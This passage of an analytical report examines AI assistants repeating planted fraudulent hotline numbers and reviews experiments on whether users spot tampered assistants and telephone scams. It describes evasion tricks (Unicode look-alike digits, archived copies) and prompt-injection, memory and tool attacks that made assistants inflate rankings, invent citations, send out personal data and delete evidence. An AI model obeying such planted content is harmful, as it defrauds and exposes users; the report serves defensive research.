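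In several tests the assistants gave the airline's correct number but also drew on pages that contained false ones. Aurascape's lead researcher, Qi Deng, regards these as near misses and expects more of the false numbers to appear in answers over time. The assistants could equally have been filtering out bad sources correctly. Without a count of how often each outcome occurred, the tests don't show which explanation is right.

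Gizmodo repeated the Emirates question after the report came out and could not get a fake number. Perplexity warned that many of the numbers online belonged to third-party agencies, declined to give any of them even when the reporter pressed, and pointed to the airline's website. That is a sensible answer, though a less convenient one. But one retest of one airline can't show whether Perplexity had changed its product or had produced a different answer that day.

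The largest study so far appeared in September 2026. Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, veterans of Israeli military intelligence, named the campaign they had found Dark Sourcery. The fullest account of their method is in *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. The researchers built a system that examined answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview, along with the sources behind each answer. It recorded an attack when an answer contained a wrong telephone number, web address or email address that came from a source someone had apparently created to spread false information. They used only English-language questions.

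On that definition they found tens of thousands of malicious pages and attacks on the customers of 374 brands. The brands include Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, TripAdvisor and four of the largest American banks (Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America). The pages were on Instagram, Tumblr, Medium, GitHub Pages, LeetCode (a site where programmers practise for job interviews), fundraising and job-search sites and, as in the 2025 reports, university sites and review pages.

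The second condition makes this better evidence of fraud than a list of wrong numbers would be, though it still depends on judging a page's purpose from its appearance. The figure of 374 counts every brand for which the system caught at least one bad answer, and the bad detail might have been a fake login page or software update with no telephone call involved. The press accounts do not say how many brands or questions the researchers tried, so the figure does not show how likely a particular customer is to see a false number. The researchers stressed that in most cases the attack succeeded on some runs of a question and failed on others.

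It is also unclear how many groups are responsible. Globes describes several hacker groups running automated campaigns. Similar pages on similar sites could come from one organisation, or from many people who bought the same software.

### Why the pages are hard to catch and to remove

These pages use content poisoning, which involves no injected instructions, so detectors that look for such instructions don't flag them. Deng says the assistant "does exactly what it was designed to do". According to Globes, the fraudsters write the numbers with emojis and special characters to get past other filters, such as those that look for known scam numbers in user posts.

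This works because a computer stores each character as a code, and Unicode, the standard that assigns the codes, contains many characters that look like an 8 to a reader. A filter searching for the ordinary 8 will miss a circled 8 or the wide 8 used in East Asian text. A language model was trained on enough odd typography to read the string as a telephone number and can write it out in normal digits. Converting every variant to its ordinary digit before checking is an easy countermeasure. The odd characters could also help defenders spot fake numbers, since an airline has little reason to print its own hotline in them.

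Another clue is that fraudsters reuse their numbers. TechSpot reports that Rivlin's false Royal Caribbean number also appeared in both Google and ChatGPT as the hotline for Disney and Princess Cruises, and Aurascape found one number listed for both Emirates and British Airways. An AI company could search its answers for numbers given for competing brands. The search would also flag some honest booking agencies, and fraudsters could evade it by paying for a separate line for each brand, though that would raise their costs.

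Removing the pages is slow, and Globes reports thousands of new malicious posts every day. The number of pages online at any moment is roughly the number added each day multiplied by the number of days each one survives. If, hypothetically, fraudsters added 2,000 pages a day and each lasted ten days, 20,000 would be online at once. Removing pages twice as fast would cut that to 10,000, but one page may be enough for an assistant to give a wrong answer.

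A fake number can persist in AI answers after a site deletes the post containing it, because a saved copy may remain at archive.org, the Internet Archive's library of old web pages. Globes reports that such copies continue to feed the AI products, which it says makes any single removal futile. OpenAI described a similar lag in 2025 after the Rivlin case. It said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited for the false cruise number seemed to be gone already, and that its information can take time to update "after abusive content is removed at the source." So an assistant may keep repeating a number even after a university promptly removes it from its server. But "futile" is too strong, since the result in the British Airways complaint was corrected.

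Lasker points out that people find a number convincing when an AI product presents it as fact and several sources repeat it. The usual advice to look for a second source helps little when one fraudster wrote all the sources.

### Wrong numbers that are not scams

Not every wrong number in an AI answer is fraudulent. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, began the audit *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* after a Reddit user posted a screenshot of ChatGPT giving a scam number for Chase. The agency put 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and three from Google. The answers contained a number 91% of the time, and 64% of those numbers appeared on the customer service pages of the company the question was about.

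The other 36% are the "incorrect" numbers of the title, but a number can be missing from those pages and still reach the company. Seer gives the example of the hotel group IHG, whose customers could find three different numbers in different places, all of which might connect them to IHG. Only 27% of the same answers matched Google's business listings, and Seer suggests that the listings hold head-office numbers, so a mismatch does not establish fraud. If each question went once to each product, about 400 answers contained a number that did not match the company's pages. Seer does not report calling any of those numbers, so its results do not show how many led to a scam.

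Seer's overall accuracy rate of 64% is lower than all its scores for individual products, which range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. An overall rate can't be lower than the worst product's rate, so the figures must measure different things, and Seer doesn't explain the difference. The agency also sells help with how brands appear in AI answers, so it gains if companies find the results alarming.

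In the audit, when an answer cited a page, the phone number was on that page 93% of the time, so the models were mostly copying numbers and seldom making them up. Of the sources they cited, 59% were third-party sites, and the most common was GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers. A poisoned answer would therefore pass the simplest automatic check, whether the cited source supports the claim, because the fraudster's page does contain the number.

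AI assistants also give out wrong contact details when no one is trying to deceive anybody, and these mistakes can be bad for the people who are contacted. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because the two assistants had given out his private number as the number for pharmacies and other businesses. In July 2025, a Reddit user complained that an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to a client of his.

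### What happens on the call

In Rivlin's case the agent took card details and someone then used the card. Graphika found that a number in one AI summary reached people who asked for sensitive account information, and it saw the same tactics aimed at users of the American payment apps Venmo and Cash App. mako's *סומכים על התשובות מה-AI?* (2026), a report in Hebrew on the Dark Sourcery study, says that some call centres steal login details and that the fraudsters build their pages around stressful situations, such as a cancelled flight or a locked bank account, so that people will phone in a hurry.

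Other call centres change the flight or make the booking as asked, but charge a fee far above the airline's own. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) describes operators who offer to carry out the request, then either demand the card number or charge much more than the real price. There is no sharp line between a fraudulent call centre and an expensive, misleading travel agency.

The overcharging version is especially hard for a bank to spot because the customer has approved a card payment to a travel business for a plausible amount. The customer may board the plane without learning that the airline would have made the change for less. Someone who finds out can try to dispute the card payment, which is usually easier than recovering a transfer.

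Banks are on the list of 374, and a fake bank hotline is a natural start to the "safe account" fraud described at the beginning. But most of the calls that reporters have described in detail were about travel, and the harm was a card charge. The live evidence does not yet show how often an AI answer leads to an authorised push payment.

### The companies' replies in 2026

Lasker and his colleagues reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading information in AI answers was outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because it could not reproduce the results consistently, since a language model's answers vary. Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted said they could not fix the problem and were not responsible for it, because nobody had breached their own systems.

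OpenAI's reason is a common one for closing a bug report, and the company had rejected Permiso's first report on similar grounds. It is a poor reason here because a false number may appear in only some answers. If it appears in one answer out of 20, a reviewer who asks the question ten times has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of never seeing it. If 10,000 customers ask the same question, about 500 of them will be given the false number. A better test would ask each question a few hundred times and record how often a false number appears, which OpenAI is much better placed to do than an outside researcher.

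Google has a stronger case than its refusal suggests, because its reward programme pays for flaws in Google's own systems, and a poisoned page on a university server is closer to spam, which Google handles separately. Its spam policy already covered hacked pages and bare lists of telephone numbers, and now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine. Pages that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the wording on AI responses to 15 May 2026 and notes that it only clarified existing rules. Four months later, the September study found the campaigns in full operation, so the policy had not stopped them.

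It is unclear whether either company has changed anything since September. The closest later evidence is about shops. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as those impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper away. These percentages may not apply to telephone numbers, because an assistant may treat shops and hotlines differently. The test does show that the rate can be measured for each chatbot, and a similar test of bank and airline hotlines would supply the first term in the equation for a loss.

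### Calls, victims and money

The only survey asking the public how often this happens comes from Virgin Media O2, a British telephone and broadband company. In April 2026 it reported that 13% of Britons had been shown a fake customer service number "via search engines or AI tools", rising to 27% of those aged 25 to 34. Another 22% were unsure whether a number they had found online was genuine. The company presented this as evidence that AI tools are directing customers to fake lines, but the 13% figure does not separate AI tools from search engines. Fake numbers were common in ordinary search results long before AI summaries existed, so the whole 13% could have come from there.

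The announcement gives neither the sample size nor the full question. People can also report only the fakes they noticed. Someone who overpaid for a flight change and suspected nothing would answer no, while someone who reached an unfamiliar but genuine call centre might answer yes. The survey found that 15% of people never take extra steps to verify a number. Dark Sourcery cites a figure from Exploding Topics that 92% of users do not verify AI answers. The questions differ, but the gap is wide enough to be a reason not to rely much on either figure.

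Virgin Media O2 says it has dealt with customers who called such numbers and were defrauded, but does not say how many. That figure would be useful, and a telephone company is one of the few organisations that could supply it. Once researchers confirm that a planted number is fraudulent, the company can check its records to see how many subscribers dialled it and how long they talked. OpenAI and Google could count how many answers contained the number and on which dates. Dividing the number of callers by the number of answers would give a rough estimate of how many people called each time the number appeared, though some callers would have found it in ordinary search results. Neither the AI companies nor the telephone companies have published such figures.

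Bank records would still be needed to learn how many callers paid, but they are unlikely to identify these cases on their own. A victim disputing a charge will probably say she called the airline, and may not remember or mention that an AI summary gave her the number, so the bank would have to ask where she found it. The clearest loss on record so far is Rivlin's $768.

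## Experiments on whether people notice a compromised assistant

Rivlin and the other callers became known because they lost money or complained. Nobody knows how many people saw the same false numbers and decided not to call, and only an experiment could count both groups. No experiment through 2026 appears to have shown people an assistant's answer containing a false telephone number or a false security alert. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which researchers tampered with assistants that help with office work and watched whether the users noticed.

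### Nine jobs for a tampered assistant

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Are You Sure?*, with 303 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Their platform, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), imitates ordinary work tools, including a working mailbox, CVs in PDF and a folder of program code. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, with an assistant running on GPT-4o. The researchers had tampered with the assistant in every task. Their attacks worked 98.9% of the time in trial runs, so nearly everyone received a corrupted answer.

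The attacks exploited people's trust that an assistant reads genuine material, that it remembers correctly and keeps separate matters apart, and that its tools work as described. Five tasks used indirect prompt injection to corrupt what the assistant read. In one, invisible text in a CV raised the applicant's ranking. In another, a hidden instruction in a depression questionnaire made the assistant report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed. Three tasks corrupted the assistant's memory. In one, an assistant that had just booked a medical appointment copied information about the user's recent heart surgery into a flight booking. The last task corrupted a tool, a ride-hailing service whose description contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

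### Noticing something and knowing what it was

The researchers asked participants whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. To count as correctly identifying it, a participant also had to describe how the output had been manipulated. In the main results, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified one.

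Both figures come from the group that saw only a disclaimer at the start. Across all three warning groups, the perception rate was 14.1%. These percentages seem to be shares of tasks rather than people, because Li and colleagues list 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack.

The attacks did not necessarily fool the other 91%. Participants never did a task with an untampered assistant, so we can't tell how many would have answered "unsure" about a good cover letter. Some of the 8.6% may have been objecting to ordinary clumsiness. The 2.7% is better evidence that people saw the attack itself, but it is a strict test, since a manager who distrusts a strange ranking and rereads the CVs is safe without knowing about the invisible text. Some attacks also left very little to see, such as a fare that was $10 too high.

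Participants rated the attack in the medical task the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but only 7.3% noticed it. Li and colleagues conclude that people know when a task is risky but don't act more safely. However, the one task questionnaire they reproduce, for the cover letters, describes the manipulation before asking how serious it is. If the other questionnaires did the same, the ratings reflect what people thought after learning about the attack and are weak evidence of how wary they were while working.

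### Warnings and expertise

Each participant saw one of three warnings. The perception rate was 8.6% with the disclaimer, which only 24% of that group recalled noticing. It was 20% with a small icon and reminder on every answer, and 25% with a dialog box that interrupted the work at a suspicious output and made the user acknowledge it. The rate of correct identification was 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the dialog box.

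Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results list 183 people with the disclaimer and 60 with each of the other warnings. Only these unequal sizes produce the overall rate of 14.1%, so they are probably the real ones.

The dialog box helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | What the attack did | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with dialog box |
|---|---|---|---|
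| Writing cover letters | Changed "University" to "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering a question from the web | Switched off the search tool and made the assistant invent its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | Sent out personal details and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Someone who has just seen a warning can reread a cover letter in a minute, but checking an itinerary or whether an email is authentic takes more work. That is plausible, but the samples are small. If the 60 people with the dialog box were spread evenly over the tasks, about 20 did each one, and 15% of 20 is three people.

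The researchers had planted the attacks themselves, so they knew which outputs to interrupt, whereas a commercial assistant would have to identify them. Participants who missed the attack despite the reminders or dialog boxes often trusted the assistant more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." A caution printed beside a fraudster's number could reassure people in the same way.

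Technical knowledge gave no visible protection. IT professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants in all three groups (6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer), and none of them noticed when the assistant recommended a malicious software package. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox, but IT professionals trailed other participants by only three or four percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test for those differences. People with a master's degree or doctorate also noticed fewer attacks than everyone else (4.6% against 10.7%), and this result is firmer because chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

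People's opinions of their own vigilance didn't predict whether they noticed attacks either. Those who said beforehand that they often or always double-check AI output noticed 8.26% of attacks, and those who said they did so less often noticed 8.22%. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys, such as Virgin Media O2's, that ask people whether they verify the phone numbers they find.

Participants who reported low trust in the assistant during the task did notice more attacks, 23% compared with 7% for those who reported higher trust. Li and colleagues treat low trust as a predictor of noticing, but they asked about trust in the same questionnaire that asked about the attack. Someone who has just spotted "Universität" in an English letter is likely to report less trust in the assistant that wrote it.

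### A chatbot that gave bad security advice

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) recorded what people did, whereas HAT-Lab mostly measured what people noticed. Fifteen volunteers, none of them security professionals, set up a Windows computer for an imaginary remote job. They believed they were testing a helpful new chatbot, which advised them on passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and the screen lock. Its advice was meant to be sound for the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or disabling the screen lock.

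Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Lit and colleagues also report that participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks using bad advice. These counts don't match, because the eight people who followed it in both tasks would account for all 16, leaving none for the four who followed some. The count of 16 may leave out tasks that people did not think they had finished. Either way, participants followed the bad advice in more than half of the tasks.

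Many participants were suspicious. Lit and colleagues classed 17 of 28 ratings of the bad chatbot as distrustful, against 8 of 42 for the good one. But four people gave the bad chatbot very low ratings and still did what it said. One of them, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness." The participants had no internet access, so they could not check the advice elsewhere, whereas a bank customer with doubts can find the bank's number on the back of her card.

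People resisted advice that clashed with common sense. Five of the six participants told to disable the screen lock distrusted the advice, while four of the six told to run several antivirus programs at once believed it, because more protection sounds better. However, one participant's rating went up after the chatbot said to disable the screen lock, apparently because it had accurately described where to find the setting. This matters for planted phone numbers, which often come with correct instructions for disputing a charge or changing a flight.

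### "Is this safe?" and "Is this done?"

Li and colleagues argue that people who receive an unexpected email ask whether it is safe, while people who have given an assistant a task ask whether the task is done. One participant, an IT professional, did report missing the risk alerts while concentrating on solving problems. But the researchers assume this difference and don't test it, which would have required a second group who received the same false content in an unsolicited email.

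Other evidence supports only part of the argument. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told everyone that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of 71 cases, so delegation did not simply stop them from asking whether the work was sound. However, they fixed the error in only 28 of the 71. Often they reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to expose the error. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error survived, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

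These were programming errors, not deception, but the same kind of weak check would also fail to catch a fraudulent number. Like Rivlin, a caller who hears a polite agent quote the right fare has done some checking. Some people even ask the assistant whether a number is safe. The programmer Willison (2024) recorded a case in which someone asked a chatbot whether a supposed Facebook support number was genuine. The chatbot wrongly said that Meta listed the number, which belonged to a scammer.

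Automation bias is an older explanation that does not depend on delegation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Its measured size varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that cadets at the West Point military academy had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% for the general public. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants could choose to consult a chatbot on reasoning problems. Once they had opened the chat, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, Shaw says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

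Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. People can often see the answer to an easy identification task without help, and those who choose to open a chat have already decided they want advice. Someone looking up a bank's number has also chosen to ask, and she can't tell whether the number is right by looking at it. Her situation is closer to that of the people who followed wrong answers 80% of the time, though an unfamiliar number is easier to check than a reasoning problem if she thinks to do it.

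### What carries over to a telephone number

Only a few experiments have tested advice about money. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose correctly by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. This is discouraging for defences that only tell users not to trust the answer completely. However, the chatbot argued for a choice, whereas a planted phone number usually just appears in the answer.

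None of these percentages can substitute for P(call | shown), the chance that someone who sees a false number calls it, because nobody in these experiments placed a call. The HAT-Lab figures measure noticing, and Lit and colleagues found that people may notice a problem and go ahead anyway. Others who notice nothing may never call, because they find another number first or solve the problem online.

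The stakes were also artificial, since HAT-Lab paid participants €9 an hour and those who accepted an inflated fare lost nothing. People might be more careful with real money, but a locked account or a cancelled flight might make them hurry, so it isn't clear whether the laboratory results overstate or understate how often people notice attacks. Only 20 of the 303 participants were 55 or older. People aged 35 and over noticed fewer attacks than younger ones (5.5% against 9.4%), so a sample with more older people might have done worse.

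The delegation argument fits a poisoned support number better than a false security alert, because the user asked for the number and is waiting for it. She did not ask about a stolen password, so an alert at the end of an email summary is unexpected, much like a phishing message, and may arouse some of the same suspicion. However, the alert appears in the assistant's own panel, unlike a phishing email. HAT-Lab had no task of this kind.

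The results on warnings may carry over best, because a bank's number is easy to check. The dialog box worked well where participants could check quickly, which suggests that an assistant could interrupt a request for a bank's hotline and ask the user to compare the number with the one on her card. The assistant would not need to know which numbers were false, but it would have to interrupt every such request, and people might learn to click through. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

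In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask volunteers to resolve a disputed card charge with an assistant's help, give half the real hotline and half a number they control, and record who calls. The group with the real number would show how many people hesitate or look elsewhere when nothing is wrong, which HAT-Lab could not measure.

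## Experiments that put people in contact with a simulated telephone fraudster

Nobody has yet run the hotline test, but researchers have mailed people a false telephone number to see who would call it. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 older people in the Chicago area by letter, email and telephone. The experiment involved no AI, but it comes closer than any other to a fraud that moves between channels.

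The participants already belonged to a long-running study of ageing at Rush University Medical Center, which gave them cognitive tests every year. Their average age was almost 86, more than three-quarters were women, and 82 had dementia.

### A letter, an email and a live caller

The first letter went out on 6 October 2021. It claimed that the agency had tried several times to reach the recipient about a possible breach of their account, and it told them to confirm their details by ringing a toll-free number or logging in to a website. Five days later a live agent began telephoning, making up to two attempts per person over the next six weeks. The researchers sent a second letter in November, and two emails to the 223 people whose addresses they had. Anyone who rang the toll-free number also reached a live agent.

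The agent spoke to 203 people, of whom 186 had answered a call and 17 had rung in. The other 441 people contacted (68.5%) never spoke to it. Of the 203, 97 were sceptical and gave nothing away, and the researchers counted 106 as "converted". Those 106 were 16.4% of everyone contacted and 52% of those who spoke to the agent.

People counted as "converted" if they talked without showing scepticism, or confirmed that they had not changed their account, name or address, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Someone who said only that she hadn't moved house would count, so the narrower figures are more useful. About 12% of the 644 gave some personal information. Close to 5%, roughly 30 people, gave the four digits, which is one in seven of those who spoke to the agent. Yu and colleagues think their estimates are low, because real fraudsters impersonate agencies that people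 have heard of.

Of the 17 people who rang in, 12 converted (71%), against 94 of the 186 who answered a call (51%). Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people who ring in are more vulnerable. With only 17 callers, a gap that large would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. People who doubted the letter could also throw it away and never be counted among the callers, whereas people who doubted the agent's call had already picked up and were counted as sceptics. So the 71% may reflect which people ring a number in a strange letter more than any effect of ringing on how wary they are.

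Every participant was due to receive both the letters and the calls. Without a group that got only the calls, the experiment could not show whether the letter made the call more believable. The letter's own effect is also hard to measure. The website recorded 246 visits but could identify only the 20 people who typed in the code from their letter or email, and others may have acted on the letter without appearing among the 17.

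The sceptics had the highest average financial literacy score, and only 4% of them had dementia, compared with 14% in each of the other groups. The converts knew the least about scams, and this remained true when the researchers left out everyone with dementia.

### Ten versions of a recorded call

Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, replaced the live agent with recorded calls. In March 2017 an automatic dialler rang 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University, 300 for each of ten versions of a scam. A recorded voice gave the pretext and asked the listener to press 1. Those who did were asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. Once they pressed any key in response, the recording explained that the call was research and asked whether it had convinced them.

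The versions differed in the number displayed, the voice, the organisation and the story. In some calls, the caller claimed to be from the IRS, the American tax authority, and in others from a "W-2 Administration" office at the university, named after the American income tax form. The university's real personnel department had objected strongly to the use of its name.

To protect the staff, the system recorded only that someone had pressed a key, and a few people said afterwards that they had typed false digits. Tu and colleagues therefore subtracted anyone who told the survey that the call had not convinced them, and called the remainder "possibly tricked". Six of the ten versions, all with a synthetic male voice, give the main results:

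| Pretext | Number displayed | Possibly tricked, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| IRS lawsuit | Washington, DC | 2 (0.7%) |
| IRS lawsuit | Local | 6 (2.0%) |
| IRS lawsuit | Toll-free | 12 (4.0%) |
| University bonus | Local | 18 (6.0%) |
| University payroll problem | Local | 21 (7.0%) |
| University payroll problem | Local, with the name "W-2 Administration" | 31 (10.3%) |

The paper's abstract reports that a spoofed caller ID had a significant effect. The last two rows directly test the effect of a displayed name, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 21 against 31 about one time in seven, before any correction for the several hypotheses the researchers tested. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of one percentage point to a rise of almost eight. The area code results support the abstract better,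 since a toll-free number did significantly better than a Washington one after correction, though Tu and colleagues call the effect small.

The organisation the caller claimed to represent mattered most. Calls using the two university pretexts without a displayed name possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, while calls using the two IRS pretexts from a Washington number possibly tricked only 3 of 600. The university calls' local number could explain some of that gap, but the university pretext still did better, by 7% to 2%, when both calls showed a local number. By then the IRS had spent years warning the public about this scam, and several people who didn't believe the call said that the IRS does not make calls like that.

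All these percentages are shares of the phones dialled. Most calls went to voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been much higher. Another 112 people saw the missed call, rang the number back and heard the same recording. Tu and colleagues do not report how many of them gave their digits, which would have allowed a second comparison between people who dial and people who answer.

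### When the victim dials the number

When a victim calls a planted support number, the fraudster has no caller ID to spoof. The assistant's description of the number, such as "official reservations line", takes its place, but the Arizona experiment gives only weak grounds for thinking that such a label adds much by itself. The stronger finding is that people respond to an organisation they deal with and a matter familiar to them. A customer who looks up her own bank's number because of a payment she doesn't recognise brings both to the call herself.

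The reasons people gave for disbelieving the recorded calls also suggest that a planted phone number has an advantage. Tu and colleagues list 30 such reasons. Sixteen were that the organisation would not make a call like this, three that the number was not the university's, and two that the person would never type those digits during an incoming call. These 21 reasons all depend on the call being incoming, so they would not occur to someone who has just dialled what they believe is their bank's number.

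Two others were suspicious because the recording prompted them for only part of their Social Security number. They said a real payroll call would have required all of it. On a fake bank line, where callers expect security questions, a fraudster could ask for the whole number without seeming odd.

The appearance of the number may matter too. Some of the staff who believed the university calls said the caller ID was the university's. It never was, and the university's phones put an extra 91 in front of every outside number. If a local area code could make a number look like the university's, a toll-free number beside a bank's name may look right to someone who has no other number to compare it with.

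A planted number also draws less attention than mass calling, because people who find it in an assistant's answer ring one at a time, from different places, and have no colleague nearby who has had the same call. In the Arizona experiment, the journalism school spotted the scam less than three hours after the calls began and soon emailed a warning to its staff. At about the same time, the university's telephone office started blocking the calls because they were overloading its lines. Complaints then led the ethics board to pause the experiment for 12 hours.

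The opposite extreme is a call that seems to come from someone the victim knows. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one of each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice, from a number they trusted. The participants found the calls highly persuasive, and the only immediate defence they could think of was a code word agreed within the family. Fraudsters behind a planted number can't do this because they don't know who will ring, so they have to rely on a generic voice and story.

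### Would you comply with this caller?

Generic stories were the least effective in the largest of these experiments. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) recruited 4,100 American adults and gave each of them one recording or transcript of a scam call. The calls used five stories: a problem with a MasterCard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a policeman calling about a grandchild, and a sister in distress. Six AI voice systems supplied the callers, with human voices for comparison. Participants rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

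Overall, 16.5% of listeners said they would comply or were unsure. The headline figure of 36% is for the story of a sister in distress, told in a cloned voice. The MasterCard story is the closest to a fake bank line, and the odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for the sister. The sister's 36.1% corresponds to odds of 0.565 (0.361/0.639), and dividing by 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for MasterCard. If both figures describe the same listeners, a little under 10% would have complied with the MasterCard caller or were unsure. The result for the Gmail story was about the same.

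The best AI voices were rated about as highly as human callers, and occasionally slightly higher. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought the voice was artificial. This is limited evidence that persuasiveness causes compliance, because the same person rated the caller and stated an intention about the same clip, and someone inclined to comply is likely to call the caller persuasive. A test of persuasiveness would have to vary it deliberately, for example by giving the same voice a better and a worse script. The differences between the five stories are stronger evidence that content matters, because participants did not choose which story they heard.

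Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profit from such calls. A fraudster would lose about $27 an hour by using a human operator at American wages. Three of the AI systems would make between $1 and $3 an hour, and the rest would lose money. Building the system would take an engineer about 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120, and the most profitable of the three would have to make calls nonstop for 226 days to recover that.

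But software can hold many conversations at once, and running ten calls in parallel would cut 226 days to about 23. The comparison with human callers favours AI too much, because call centres can hire where wages are far below American ones, and the number of fraudulent call centres with human staff suggests that many of them make money. The estimate also relies on what survey participants said they would do.

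The economics would be different if victims called a planted number. A fraudster who dials strangers spends much of the day on people who don't answer or who hang up, while the operator of a fake hotline talks only to people who want help. Each hour of calls would therefore earn more, whether a person or an AI handled them, so the fraudster would have less need for AI at this stage. AI would still help if a poisoned page brought in more calls than the staff could answer.

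### Telling a synthetic voice from a human one

Advice on AI scams often includes listening for an artificial voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognize one. They played 16 short clips of scam calls to 22 Americans. Half the clips were made with commercial speech software, and two men recorded the other half from the same scripts. Participants labelled each clip "AI", "human" or "uncertain" and rated their confidence.

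Participants correctly identified whether a voice was AI or human 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing, which isn't quite right, because they counted "uncertain" as a wrong answer but compared the result with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Someone who picked at random from all three options would be right a third of the time. Their measure of sensitivity is better evidence. It compares how often people labelled an AI voice "AI" with how often they gave a human voice that label. It was about zero, so participants could hardly tell the two apart.

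The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Participants took hesitation, breathing and emotion as signs of a person and smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine, but the researchers had written "uh" and "um" into both sets of scripts. This may have made the human clips sound odd, since few people can read a scripted "um" aloud naturally. A real fraudster, talking freely, might be easier to recognise as human.

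Listeners were more accurate in two earlier studies reviewed in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), at 73% and 80%, but those studies used voices that fell short of the best commercial software. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports that cloned voices now sound as realistic as recordings of people. Participants in the survey of 4,100 also had trouble telling the two apart. They correctly labelled 70% of the AI voices but recognised only 24% to 46% of the human voices as human, so they tended to judge voices to be AI whether or not they were.

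Recognising a synthetic voice might not protect someone from telephone fraud. One of Bhatti and colleagues' participants decided that a clip was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services." That is a sensible explanation, because many banks do answer the phone with a machine. In the Arizona experiment, a recorded human voice possibly tricked 6 people out of 300 and a synthetic one 2, a difference well within chance. For someone who has rung what she thinks is her bank, whether the voice is human or synthetic is poor evidence of whether the call is fraudulent.

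### What each experiment measured

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that affects the rates they report.

| Experiment | Contact | Who placed the call | What the main rate counts | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Letters, emails and a live human agent | The agent (186 conversations) or the participant (17) | Talking without scepticism or giving details | None for this experiment; explanation afterwards |
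| Tu and colleagues | One recorded message | The researchers' dialler; 112 people rang back | Pressing keys when asked for four digits, less those who said it had not convinced them | None; explanation during the call |
| Heiding and colleagues | One recording or transcript | Nobody | Saying "yes" or "unsure" | Recruits answering a survey |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Sixteen recorded clips | Nobody | Naming the source of the voice correctly | Full consent, no deception |

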